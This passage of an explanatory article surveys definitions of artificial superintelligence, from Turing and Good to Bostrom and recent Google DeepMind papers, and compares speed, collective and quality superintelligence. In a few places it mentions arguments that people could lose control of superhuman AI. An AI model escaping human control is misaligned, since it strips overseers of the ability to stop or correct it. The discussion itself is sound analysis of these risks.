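# Artificial superintelligence: what it means to exceed humans in every domain, and what living alongside smarter agents would involve

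## Where the idea comes from and what the words mean

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system that far exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains, including persuasion, planning and judgement as well as mathematics and engineering. The threshold differs between definitions, partly because writers compare the system with different human benchmarks, such as a typical adult, the best expert in each field or a large organisation. The idea is about as old as the electronic computer, but the terms for it have changed several times since.

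### From Turing to Bostrom

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of performance, because he thought the ordinary meaning of "think" was too loose to settle it. In the test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and has to tell which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years computers would do well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

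Later definitions of superintelligence also rely on performance rather than inner nature. Turing's test is less useful here because it checks only for likeness to a person, so it can't measure abilities beyond a person's. A machine that answered hard sums instantly would reveal that it was a machine. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the witness takes thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621, which is a hundred too low. Such delays and mistakes would help a machine pass.

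A year later Turing made the case on the radio. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) draws on the surviving transcripts of talks by five British computing pioneers, one of whom said that the world's working electronic digital computers could be counted on one hand. The first speaker, Douglas Hartree, insisted that a machine only carries out "literally and blindly" what a programmer has thought out for it. Turing, on 15 May, thought it "not altogether unreasonable" to describe digital computers as brains, because a digital computer is universal, meaning that with the right program it can replace any machine that takes in data and prints out results. If a brain is a machine of that sort, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. Turing also said that programmers don't always know what they have ordered, since a program's consequences can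 surprise the person who wrote it. A reviewer of the talk noted the worry Turing attributed to his opponents about where humans would be if machines could think.

The argument from universality does not stop at the human level, and the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, saw what this implied. In a lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) remarked that people could have a good enough machine design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, ending in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) called such a machine "ultraintelligent" and defined it as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He thought it more likely than not that someone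 would build one within the twentieth century, which was wrong. His guess about the design has proved much more accurate. He expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and declined to guess what principles its successors would devise.

The next landmark is a talk that Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted the creation of greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He thought it could come from computers, large networks together with their users, very close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the human brain. He also thought Good had stopped short of the disturbing implication that a machine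 of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

Vinge's word "singularity" still causes confusion because people use it loosely to mean superintelligence. He used it to mean the point in history past which existing models of the future stop working, and he expected superintelligence to bring that point about.

The word "superintelligence" is widely used today largely because of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, applied it to an intellect that is much smarter than the best human minds in nearly all fields, among which he counted social skills and wisdom as well as scientific creativity. He excluded companies and the scientific community because he did not consider them intellects. They can do things that no individual can, but he argued that they are worse than one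 person at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the term to a general audience, and The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that this dense work of philosophy had become a best-seller. Companies have since started using the word in names. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to co-found a start-up called Safe Superintelligence, and Meta set up its Superintelligence Labs in 2025.

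Bostrom's forecasts changed more than his definition did. His 1998 paper made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom (2009) wrote that even human-level AI did not seem imminent and might take decades or centuries. A bad forecast of when superintelligence might arrive is not evidence that the concept makes no sense.

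### Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

All these definitions depend on the word "intelligence", which is itself poorly defined. The most widely used solution comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. They compared ten definitions, most of them by psychologists, and found three common features: an individual interacting with an environment, a goal at which the individual can succeed or fail, and enough novelty in the environment that the individual has to learn. They had chosen ten definitions with a similar emphasis and discussed separately those that fit less well. From the common features they derived a working definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

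An agent here is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Legg and Hutter call the signals it receives from its environment perceptions and the signals it sends back actions. The environment can be a chessboard, a stock market or a conversation. A machine may not understand an explanation of its goal, so Legg and Hutter convey the goal through rewards, as experimenters do with animals.

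In this sense, intelligence is the effect of an agent's capacities, whatever they are. Reasoning, planning and memory count because they help an agent succeed, and a capacity that no human has would count for the same reason. The definition can therefore be used to compare people with machines that work quite differently. It also covers much more than cleverness at school subjects. Someone who can calm an angry crowd or judge whom to trust is achieving goals in a difficult environment. Bostrom likewise explicitly includes creativity, social intuition and wisdom alongside "book-smarts".

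One might object that an agent could have great ability and no wish to use it. Legg and Hutter grant that such an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but reply that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. That answer is reasonable if the aim is to measure what a system does, but less satisfying for anyone who wants to know what an idle system could do if somebody gave it a goal. The phrase "a wide range" also doesn't specify which environments to include or how much each should count. Legg and Hutter address this with a formula that weights environments by their complexity.

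### Why IQ is the wrong scale

An IQ score measures a person's position relative to other people. The original quotient was a child's mental age divided by the child's actual age, multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old scored 120. Modern tests fit scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, in the United States, usually a standard deviation of 15. Legg and Hutter note that, for humans, these tests are among the most statistically reliable tools in psychology and predict academic performance well.

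This scale does not extend well to machines. On a curve with those parameters, a score of 200 is about 6.7 standard deviations above the mean, a level that roughly one person in 77 billion would reach. There are only about eight billion people. An IQ of 1,000 therefore has no clear meaning for an AI, because the scale ranks people against each other and the population is far too small for anyone to rank that high. Adding machines to the comparison group would not help much. As Legg and Hutter point out, some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the distribution would shift with each advance in technology.

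IQ tests also assume that the person taking them isn't just using special-purpose tricks for answering IQ questions. That assumption is safe for humans, because people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, but it can fail for a computer. A programmer could combine separate routines for number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies, and the resulting program might earn a respectable score while being nearly useless at anything else.

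### What the definitions leave open

Bostrom's definition does not specify how the system works or whether it is conscious. His *FAQ* (1998) allows for a classical AI program, a neural network, a network of computers or a human brain with extra circuitry, and his paper of the same year adds cultured brain tissue. The word "artificial" in ASI limits the term to machines, but they can be of any design.

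There is good reason for the definition not to specify how the system is built. A definition tied to one design would go out of date with that design, and it would not tell people how the system's abilities compare with theirs, which is mostly what they want to know. Turing had earlier taken a similar approach. He wanted his test to admit a machine whose builders cannot satisfactorily describe how it works because they developed it largely by experiment. Today's large neural networks fit that description fairly well, since their abilities come from training and their makers only partly understand them.

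Consciousness means having experiences, such as the feeling of pain or the look of red. Vinge combined it with ability when he wrote of computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, while Bostrom treated the two separately. If a system negotiates better than any diplomat, it gets the better deal whether or not it feels anything, and an observer can establish this without knowing whether the system is conscious. Having experiences also doesn't require great intelligence, since a mouse may well feel pain. Whether an AI system has experiences matters a great deal for how people ought to treat it, but superior performance alone doesn't show whether it does.

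### Narrow systems, AGI and ASI

A domain is a class of cognitive tasks on which performance can be compared, such as chess, medical diagnosis or negotiation. Machines have long outperformed people in single domains, and were already better at arithmetic before Turing wrote about machine intelligence. A narrow superhuman system outperforms people in only one domain or a few. A chess engine, for example, searches through possible moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. It beats every human grandmaster but cannot write a letter. AlphaFold, developed by Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. For many proteins, it takes minutes to predict a structure that laboratories might have needed months or years of experiments to determine.

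A chess engine is an agent in a very small world, since it selects moves in order to win. AlphaFold only makes predictions, and people decide what to do with them. A system can therefore be far above human level in a domain while pursuing few goals or none. This matters because the worry about losing control to machines is mainly about agents.

Machines can play chess well largely through brute-force search, so skill at chess is not the mark of general intelligence that people once took it to be. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a review of Bostrom's 2014 book, notes that an unremarkable adult can discuss almost any topic, often in more than one language, play a variety of games, serve on a jury, and plan for a retirement decades away. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs most cognitive tasks about as well as a person. ASI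 requires similar breadth at a far higher level, so a thousand separate systems, each the best at a different game, would not amount to ASI if none of them could do the work of a lawyer or a biologist.

Real systems don't have to pass through these stages in order. A machine can be far ahead of people in some domains while still behind in others, so there may be no single day on which it reaches "human level".

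### The intelligence explosion

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argues, such a machine could design better machines, these could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that Vinge quotes in full. Chalmers observes in *The Singularity* that many writers now call this runaway process the singularity.

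The argument does not show that machines able to design better machines than people can would produce ever better ones at an ever faster rate. Each improvement might be harder to find than the one before. But the concept of superintelligence does not depend on this acceleration. A system that reached the same level through fifty years of ordinary human engineering would still be a superintelligence. Bostrom presents the explosion, completed within weeks or even hours, as one type of scenario, and allows for a more gradual transition involving many systems.

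The two most important questions about the idea remain. Is superiority in every domain well defined, when there are so many domains and they differ so much? And if a machine reaches it, what follows for the people who have to live alongside that machine?

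## What the definitions of superintelligence require

A claim that a machine is better than people is incomplete until someone specifies which people, at which tasks, by how much and under what conditions. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, criticizes definitions of AGI for omitting such details. A phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves out which humans and tasks are meant and how much access and effort each side gets, which largely determine whether a system qualifies. Aguilera Briones applied rival definitions to the claim that existing systems count as AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on a psychological profile of abilities or on how efficiently a system picks up new skills. One person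 did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are tentative. The disagreement between them is harder to dismiss because each definition was applied to the same evidence.

Definitions of ASI have the same gaps. A complete definition has to specify the reference group (the humans the system must beat), how many domains the system must cover, and how large its lead must be. It also has to set the conditions of the comparison: how much time and money each side gets, what tools the humans may use, and whether many copies of an AI count as one competitor or many. Most authors specify about half of these details.

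### Seven definitions side by side

Good's 1965 definition compares the machine with any person, however clever, while Bostrom's 1998 definition compares it with the best human brains. In his 2014 book, Bostrom tentatively defined superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes this wording in a list of competing definitions.

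"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, grades AI systems by how well they perform and how broad they are. The top grade, artificial superintelligence (ASI), is for a general system that outperforms 100 per cent of humans. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that people would by default lose control of superhuman AI (summarised by AI Frontiers, 2025). They define a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering, where steering means choosing actions that lead to a wanted outcome.

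The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 open letter calling for a prohibition, refers to systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". That phrase appears in the paragraph of context above the demand, while the demand itself uses the word "superintelligence" without defining it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, uses a very large organisation as the standard of comparison instead of an individual human.

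| Definition | Humans to beat | Domains covered | Margin | Time and resources | Tools for the humans | One AI or many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any person, however clever | All intellectual activities | Far | Open | Open | A machine |
| Bostrom, 1998 and 2006 | The best human brains | Practically every field | Much smarter | Open | Open | One intellect, possibly on networked computers |
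| Bostrom, 2014 | "Humans" | Virtually all domains of interest | Great | Open | Open | An intellect, possibly a collective |
| Morris and colleagues, top level | Every adult with the relevant skill | A very high share of cognitive tasks, probably not all | Any lead | Open | Explicitly undecided | Open |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Any human | Almost every kind of prediction and steering | Much more capable | Open | Open | A mind |
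| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significant | Open | Open | Open |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | Reliably better and ten times faster | Ten years for the humans, a year or less for the AI | Technology of 2010 | One system, possibly of millions of copies |

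The definitions are loose about which humans a system must exceed. In the Statement, "all humans" could mean each human individually or humanity working together, which would be far harder to exceed. Bostrom's 2014 wording drops "best", so a system could meet it by greatly exceeding ordinary human performance without matching a top specialist, though he probably didn't intend to weaken the requirement. Press reports loosen the wording further. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described the Statement's subject as AI "vastly more capable than humans", which implies a bigger margin than the original and doesn't mention how many tasks are involved.

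Even within Google DeepMind, three papers co-authored by Shane Legg use different reference groups. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the skill in question, so a test of written English would leave out people who aren't fluent in English. Genewein and colleagues use organised groups of experts. A representative sample makes sense for general faculties such as memory and attention, which Burnell and colleagues want to measure, but it would be easy to outperform in specialised work. A thousand randomly chosen adults would include only a handful of doctors, so a system could outscore 99 per cent of the sample at diagnosis and still be worse than an ordinary doctor.

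Measuring whether a system beats the best human is also harder than measuring whether it beats a typical one. Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a system to match the highest score in their sample on every faculty, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. A bigger sample would probably contain a higher maximum. Chess ratings identify the strongest player in the world, but nobody keeps a comparable ranking of negotiators or of people with good judgement.

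On coverage, Good is the only author in the table who makes no exceptions. The rest write "virtually", "practically", "almost" or "essentially", or leave room in some other way. Morris and colleagues come closest to giving a number. They expect the required share of tasks to be very high but probably below 100 per cent, because people are generally intelligent without being consistent at everything, and they leave the exact share to future research. They don't require physical skills, but they do require some other abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. They also suggest that an ASI might do things no person can, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals.

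Definitions of superintelligence use words such as "far", "much" and "greatly" for the margin by which it must exceed humans, but these words don't correspond to any measurement. Chalmers uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "superintelligence", or "AI++", for one that is far more intelligent, for instance as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Nobody knows how to measure that distance, and Chalmers assumes for the sake of argument that a single measure of intelligence exists. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) sets a margin that can be checked, requiring a superintelligence to beat ensembles of experts by a statistically significant amount in every family of tasks tested. But statistical significance only indicates that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so a tiny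 lead would pass with enough trials.

Few of the definitions in the table specify time or tools, although either can reverse a result. A system may beat a lawyer who has ten minutes to review a contract but lose to the same lawyer given a week. Chalmers distinguishes speed from intelligence, so a machine that only runs faster does not count as more intelligent. Burnell and colleagues also leave speed off their list of cognitive faculties, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections. They still want evaluators to measure it, since a system that books a flight in a minute is more useful than one that takes six hours.

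A fair comparison between people and machines has to settle which tools each may use. Burnell and colleagues would give both the same access to external tools, but they would also evaluate an AI system as a whole, including any tools its makers have built in. They acknowledge that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Morris and colleagues do not decide whether the human competitors may use AI, and think the answer may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, they would compare it with a person who has modern driver-assistance technology, because that is the realistic alternative.

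### DeepMind's threshold and the moving target

Genewein and colleagues note that a single ASI might consist of millions of instances working in parallel, much as many copies of a language model run at once today. They therefore compare it with a large group of humans, rather than decide exactly when the instances count as one competitor and when they count as many. The ASI has to exceed the best that a well-coordinated group, recruited from the whole human population, could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best individual member or through a team of the ideal size. In fiction, for example, ten thousand people would probably write a bad novel together, so the system would have to beat the best novelist the group could find.

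They then imagine tens of thousands of coordinated experts, about as many people as work in an entire specialised research field or a large corporation, spending ten years on a single problem with the technology, textbooks and other cultural resources of 2010. An ASI should reliably do better than this group in no more than about a tenth of the time. If there were thirty thousand experts, they would put in 300,000 person-years of work, and the system would have about a year to beat their result.

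The definition specifies a date because people with better education and instruments can do more, so any bar set by human performance rises as human technology, including AI, improves. Genewein and colleagues take this to its extreme: humans could always match a superintelligence by first building one and then having it do the task, so no machine could ever qualify. Fixing the equipment at 2010 rules this out as long as the time is also limited, because a group with unlimited time could start with 2010 technology and develop modern AI and beyond. Genewein and colleagues judge that tens of thousands of people would not be able to build the ASI first in ten years. This is consistent with history, since far more people were at work in the real world and had not built one by 2020.

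Fixing the date makes the comparison less relevant every year to the people who would have to deal with the system. Scientists in 2026 have AI assistants that nobody had in 2010, so a machine might beat the 2010 group comfortably and be only a modest improvement on what a present-day laboratory can do with its own AI. A fixed date is a sensible way to decide whether a machine counts as superintelligent. To judge whether people could still check the machine's work or resist it, the comparison should instead move with the date, because they would use the tools they had at the time.

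The contest also can't be held in practice, because it would require assembling thirty thousand experts and taking away everything invented since 2010. The nearest evidence is what whole fields achieved during the 2010s, but the comparison is approximate because those researchers adopted new tools as they appeared and were rarely all working on one problem. Genewein and colleagues describe their terms as informal, and intend the numbers to show that ASI is a clear step above AGI rather than to serve as a test.

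They also consider an alternative definition that needs no date. Under it, a system is an ASI if it performs virtually identically alone and when working with a large group of humans, because the humans are then adding nothing. They reject this "human obsolescence" definition for two reasons. First, it sets a higher bar, possibly much higher, since people who use AI to amplify their own abilities might go on contributing something useful long after the AI had outclassed every unaided organisation. Second, it invites the mistake of thinking that people would be obsolete in every sense. Even if they had no thinking left to add, it would still take people to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile.

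The first reason is a fair point about where to put the threshold. The second is weaker because Genewein and colleagues assume that humans will still be the ones using the system, which people who worry about loss of control dispute. Someone who can't improve any of a chess engine's moves may still decide to play chess, but only if they can start and stop the engine.

Like DeepMind's researchers, the physicist Anthony Aguirre compares the machine with groups of people. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), he describes superintelligence as able to perform intellectual feats that no human "or even collection of humans" can. As a bare minimum, he suggests a large number of AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at a hundred times human speed with enormous memory and excellent coordination. He compares dealing with superintelligence to negotiating with a more advanced civilisation.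 Aguirre's minimum describes the machine itself, whereas DeepMind's threshold is a level of results, so a quite different kind of system could meet DeepMind's threshold.

### Four test cases

The differences between the definitions are easier to see with four example systems. AlphaFold is real, and the other three are hypothetical: a single AI slightly better than the best expert at everything, a million copies of an AGI at the level of the median human, and a system that is superb in every domain but one.

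| Definition | AlphaFold | Slightly better than the best expert at everything | A million copies of a median-human AGI | Superb in all domains but one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | No | No | Unclear | No |
| Bostrom, 1998 and 2006 | No | No | Unclear | Yes, usually |
| Bostrom, 2014 | No | Depends who "humans" are | Unclear | Yes |
| Morris and colleagues, top level | No | Yes | Unclear | Probably |
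| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | No | Probably not | Unclear | Yes |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | No | No, but close to it in kind | Only if it beats the expert groups | Yes |

The definitions in the table agree only about AlphaFold, which none of them counts as superintelligence. Morris and colleagues classify it as superhuman, because it predicts protein structures better than the world's top scientists, but as narrow, because it does nothing else. Genewein and colleagues exclude it by name. Elsewhere, people sometimes call a program "superintelligent" when it beats humans at one task, a standard that a pocket calculator also meets.

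The definitions in the table, including those in the two Google DeepMind papers, disagree on whether an AI slightly better than the best expert at everything is superintelligent. Morris and colleagues would count it, because they require only that a system outperform everyone, by any margin. Genewein and colleagues require it to outperform a research field's worth of people. They say that a system at, but not above, expert level across a broad range of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. The definitions that include "far" or "much" exclude an AI with only a slight lead if the comparison is made field by field.

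That exclusion seems odd when the AI is compared with individual people. No human is the world's best surgeon, novelist, tax lawyer and topologist at once. A single AI that was only slightly better than the best person in each of those fields would be far more capable overall than anyone who has ever lived. It could also combine its skills, for instance by using a technique from topology to solve a problem in medicine, which a group of specialists can do only if the right two happen to talk. The DeepMind threshold is about a separate question, whether such a system could outdo a well-run organisation that employed all those specialists.

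Nearly every definition leaves open whether a crowd of copies, such as the million here, is one thing. Bostrom's 1998 paper gives reasons for both answers. It allows a superintelligence to be "an ensemble of networked computers", which sounds like a million linked copies. But copies that send each other messages are organised much like a company, and Bostrom did not regard companies as intellects. He also mentioned that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, but that shortcoming might not apply to the copies, since one could speak for the rest after quickly consulting them.

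Genewein and colleagues avoid the puzzle by treating the copies as a single system and looking at what they produce. Whether the copies meet the definition is then an empirical question, as it should be. A million average minds may not match one expert, just as a million average chess players voting on each move might not beat a grandmaster. But copies that never tire and share what they learn might do far better than a million average people.

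The last case mostly depends on what counts as a domain. Good's "all" excludes a system with even one gap, while the other definitions include it. But a gap can be trivial or serious. Burnell and colleagues divide human cognition into ten faculties, among them memory, reasoning and social cognition, and expect that a significant weakness in any one would leave a system unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. If they had divided cognition into ten thousand parts, a gap in one might never matter.

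Whether a system qualifies also depends on which domain it lacks. Bostrom's earlier definition names social skills, so a system with none would be a doubtful case, even though "practically every field" leaves room for an exception. Morris and colleagues would probably reject a system that could not learn new skills, whatever else it could do. A system that was very bad only at writing limericks would be a superintelligence by any reasonable standard but not by Good's, which suggests that Good's standard is too strict to be very useful.

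### What companies mean by the word

Companies use "superintelligence" both for a level of ability and for a kind of product. OpenAI's early use was close to the definitions in the table. In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who then led the company, wrote in their recommendations on governing superintelligence that it was conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and carry out as much productive activity as one of the largest corporations. Like Genewein and colleagues, they compared AI with organisations as well as individuals. Their standard is weaker because it covers "most" domains rather than "virtually all", and because a system could match a corporation's total output without doing better work than it on any particular problem.

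In a July 2025 letter, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described "personal superintelligence" as an assistant that knows its users well and helps them pursue their goals, create things and be better friends. He contrasted this with the view that superintelligence should be directed centrally at automating all valuable work. His description identifies whom the system is for but gives no reference group or margin, so it doesn't match any row of the table. An assistant well below expert level could do much of what he describes, and so could a system far above DeepMind's threshold.

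Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" is further from the definitions in the table. Mustafa Suleyman introduced the term in November 2025 for very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He described systems that focus on particular problems, tend to be domain-specific and operate within limits, in contrast to an unbounded entity with a high degree of autonomy. Medicine was one of his examples. Every definition in the table requires breadth, so a system that was superhuman only in medicine would meet none of them, and Morris and colleagues would put it in the same class as AlphaFold. There may be good safety reasons to prefer such systems, but they are not superintelligences in Bostrom's sense.

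"Humanist" also adds a condition about purpose. A system that stopped serving people would no longer be a humanist superintelligence, even if its abilities had not changed. The definitions in the table concern ability alone, so they apply equally to systems that help people and systems that harm them. This makes them more useful for discussing the risks, because a definition that guarantees good behaviour excludes the dangerous systems.

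The Statement says that "many leading AI companies" aim to build systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, but these differences complicate that description. It is a reasonable summary of what OpenAI's leaders and Google DeepMind's researchers have described. Zuckerberg and Suleyman also use the word "superintelligence", but their explanations of it don't commit their companies to that goal.

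Money can also depend on the wording. OpenAI publicly defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* cites reporting from December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a different criterion, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Profits depend on prices, competitors and customers as well as on what a system can do, so a very capable system could fail that test in a crowded market. Aguilera Briones argues that a company's stake in the verdict compromises the independence of its criterion but does not make it false. The same concern applies to Google DeepMind's threshold, although a company that wanted to announce superintelligence early would be unlikely to set the bar as high as tens of thousands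 of experts.

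## Faster, more numerous, or different in kind

A machine could outdo people by thinking as they do in less time, by putting more minds to work, or by thinking in ways that people can't. Bostrom's 2014 book treats these as three forms of superintelligence. Each form has a different limit. Some writers accept that machines could be faster and more numerous than people but deny that they could think in a fundamentally better way.

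### The three forms, with an example of each

Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can, but "much faster", by which he means several powers of ten. His example is a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a brain in software, running on fast hardware. At a thousand times the original's speed, the copy would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's example of an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed, which could read a book in seconds and finish a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

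The rest of the world would seem very slow to a much faster mind. Bostrom writes that at ten thousand times normal speed, a dropped teacup would seem to fall for several hours. This is somewhat too long, since a one-metre fall would seem to take about an hour and a quarter. At a thousand times normal speed, the same fall would seem to take about seven and a half minutes, and a ten-second remark would seem to last nearly three hours. Bostrom expects fast minds to prefer digital work and each other's company.

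The emulation might not count as superintelligent. Chalmers does not treat extra speed as extra intelligence. Bostrom's definition also doesn't specify which human the system resembles, and Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum encyclopedia entry, *Speed superintelligence*, restates it in terms of a "typical" human mind. A typical person with 2.7 years of study time in every day would overtake specialists in many subjects, though perhaps not in those that depend on rare talent. The emulation would also fall well short of DeepMind's threshold in total thinking time, since it would do a thousand years of thinking in a year, compared with the 300,000 person-years of the experts it has to outperform.

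A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform "any current cognitive system" across a wide range of very general domains. A million coordinated copies of one person, all running at normal speed, would match the experts' 300,000 years of work in under four months if they could divide it up.

Bostrom's example is MegaEarth, a planet with a million times Earth's population and the same communication technology. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. A million copies of one person would not get this benefit, because if the original is not a Newton, none of the copies is. They would have to gain by dividing the work, specialising after being copied, and wasting less effort on rivalry than a human organisation does.

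Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". He requires its thinking to surpass ours by at least as much as ours surpasses that of chimpanzees, dolphins or elephants. A chimpanzee whose brain ran a thousand times faster would presumably still be unable to do algebra, and a million cooperating chimpanzees would probably fail too. Bostrom argues that the human advantage comes largely from how the brain is built. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than people, and small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have language and make plans without the support of a large civilisation.

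He finds a second clue in people who lack one specific ability. Someone with congenital amusia can't recognise or hum a simple tune but is normal in most other respects, which suggests that some abilities need dedicated circuits as well as general intelligence. So there may be useful abilities that no human has the circuits for. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody can describe such an ability in any detail.

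Any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, so Bostrom says their "indirect reach" is equal. Their direct reach, meaning what they can do without first building something smarter, may differ greatly.

### How waiting limits speed

Faster thinking shortens only the thinking part of a project. Cells still take days to grow in a dish, and researchers running a clinical trial still have to follow their patients. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about AI researchers, who would have to wait for experiments to finish, large simulations to run and factories to make better chips.

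Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law for this kind of problem. If a share *w* of a project is waiting and the rest is thinking, then thinking *s* times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*).

Suppose a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster does the thinking in a little over three days, but the experiments still take a year. The whole project goes about 9.9 times faster, which is 1/(0.1 + 0.9/1000). A mind a million times faster would finish the thinking in less than five minutes, and the project would still take a year.

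| Share of the project spent waiting | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is 1,000 times faster | Upper limit at any speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

DeepMind's threshold requires results about ten times sooner than the human experts would get them. If a tenth of the experts' time is unavoidable waiting, a machine can approach that threshold by working faster but never reach it.

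A better researcher might reduce the waiting that this calculation treats as unavoidable, by needing fewer experiments, running several at once, or replacing some with simulations. If the fast mind in the example could halve its waiting to six months, the overall speed-up would rise from 9.9 to 19.6, whereas increasing its thinking speed from a thousand to a million times human speed would add less than 1 per cent. Once thinking is very fast, most of the remaining gain therefore depends on choosing experiments well, which may depend more on the quality of the thinking than on its speed.

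### Work that cannot be divided

Adding more minds doesn't shorten the waiting either, and it doesn't speed up work that has to be done in order. A mathematician often can't begin the second half of a proof before knowing how the first half came out. Suppose that one of the ten-year project's nine years of thinking is a single chain of reasoning, in which each step depends on the last, and that the other eight can be divided perfectly among a million copies running at normal speed. The copies would finish those eight years' work in about four minutes. They would still need a year for the chain of reasoning and a year for the experiments, so the project would take two years, compared with just over one for the single fast emulation.

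*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, concludes from this that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at anything the group can do. "Comparable" has to mean that both do the same total amount of thinking. In the guide's example, one person working ten times faster finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side are only a bit quicker than one. A group might still benefit from varied knowledge and approaches, although the guide points out that one fast mind could try varied approaches in turn.

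Copies also have to coordinate. A million of them form about 500 billion pairs, so they can't all talk to each other, and someone has to decide who needs to know what. Genewein and colleagues expect AI groups to handle this better than human organisations, since an AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee and would need fewer layers of management. They are unsure how much a group of near-identical AI systems gains from working together, because human groups benefit from their members' differences.

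The history of science suggests that adding researchers brings diminishing returns. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their traditional rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter attributes this to the scientific community's limited capacity to notice and absorb new work, while others reply that earlier scientists made the easier discoveries. AI copies that share what they learn might largely avoid the first problem, but they would still face the harder discoveries that remain. Genewein and colleagues think a company could run about twenty times as many AI researchers within hours by taking computers off other work, whereas training human researchers takes years.

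### The advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that AI systems have over brains, all of which grow as computers improve. The last column below matches each advantage to the form of superintelligence it mainly supports.

| Advantage | What it allows | Form it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Taking in several books within seconds | Speed |
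| Internal processing speed | Doing more steps per second, or more steps side by side | Speed, and collective where the steps run side by side |
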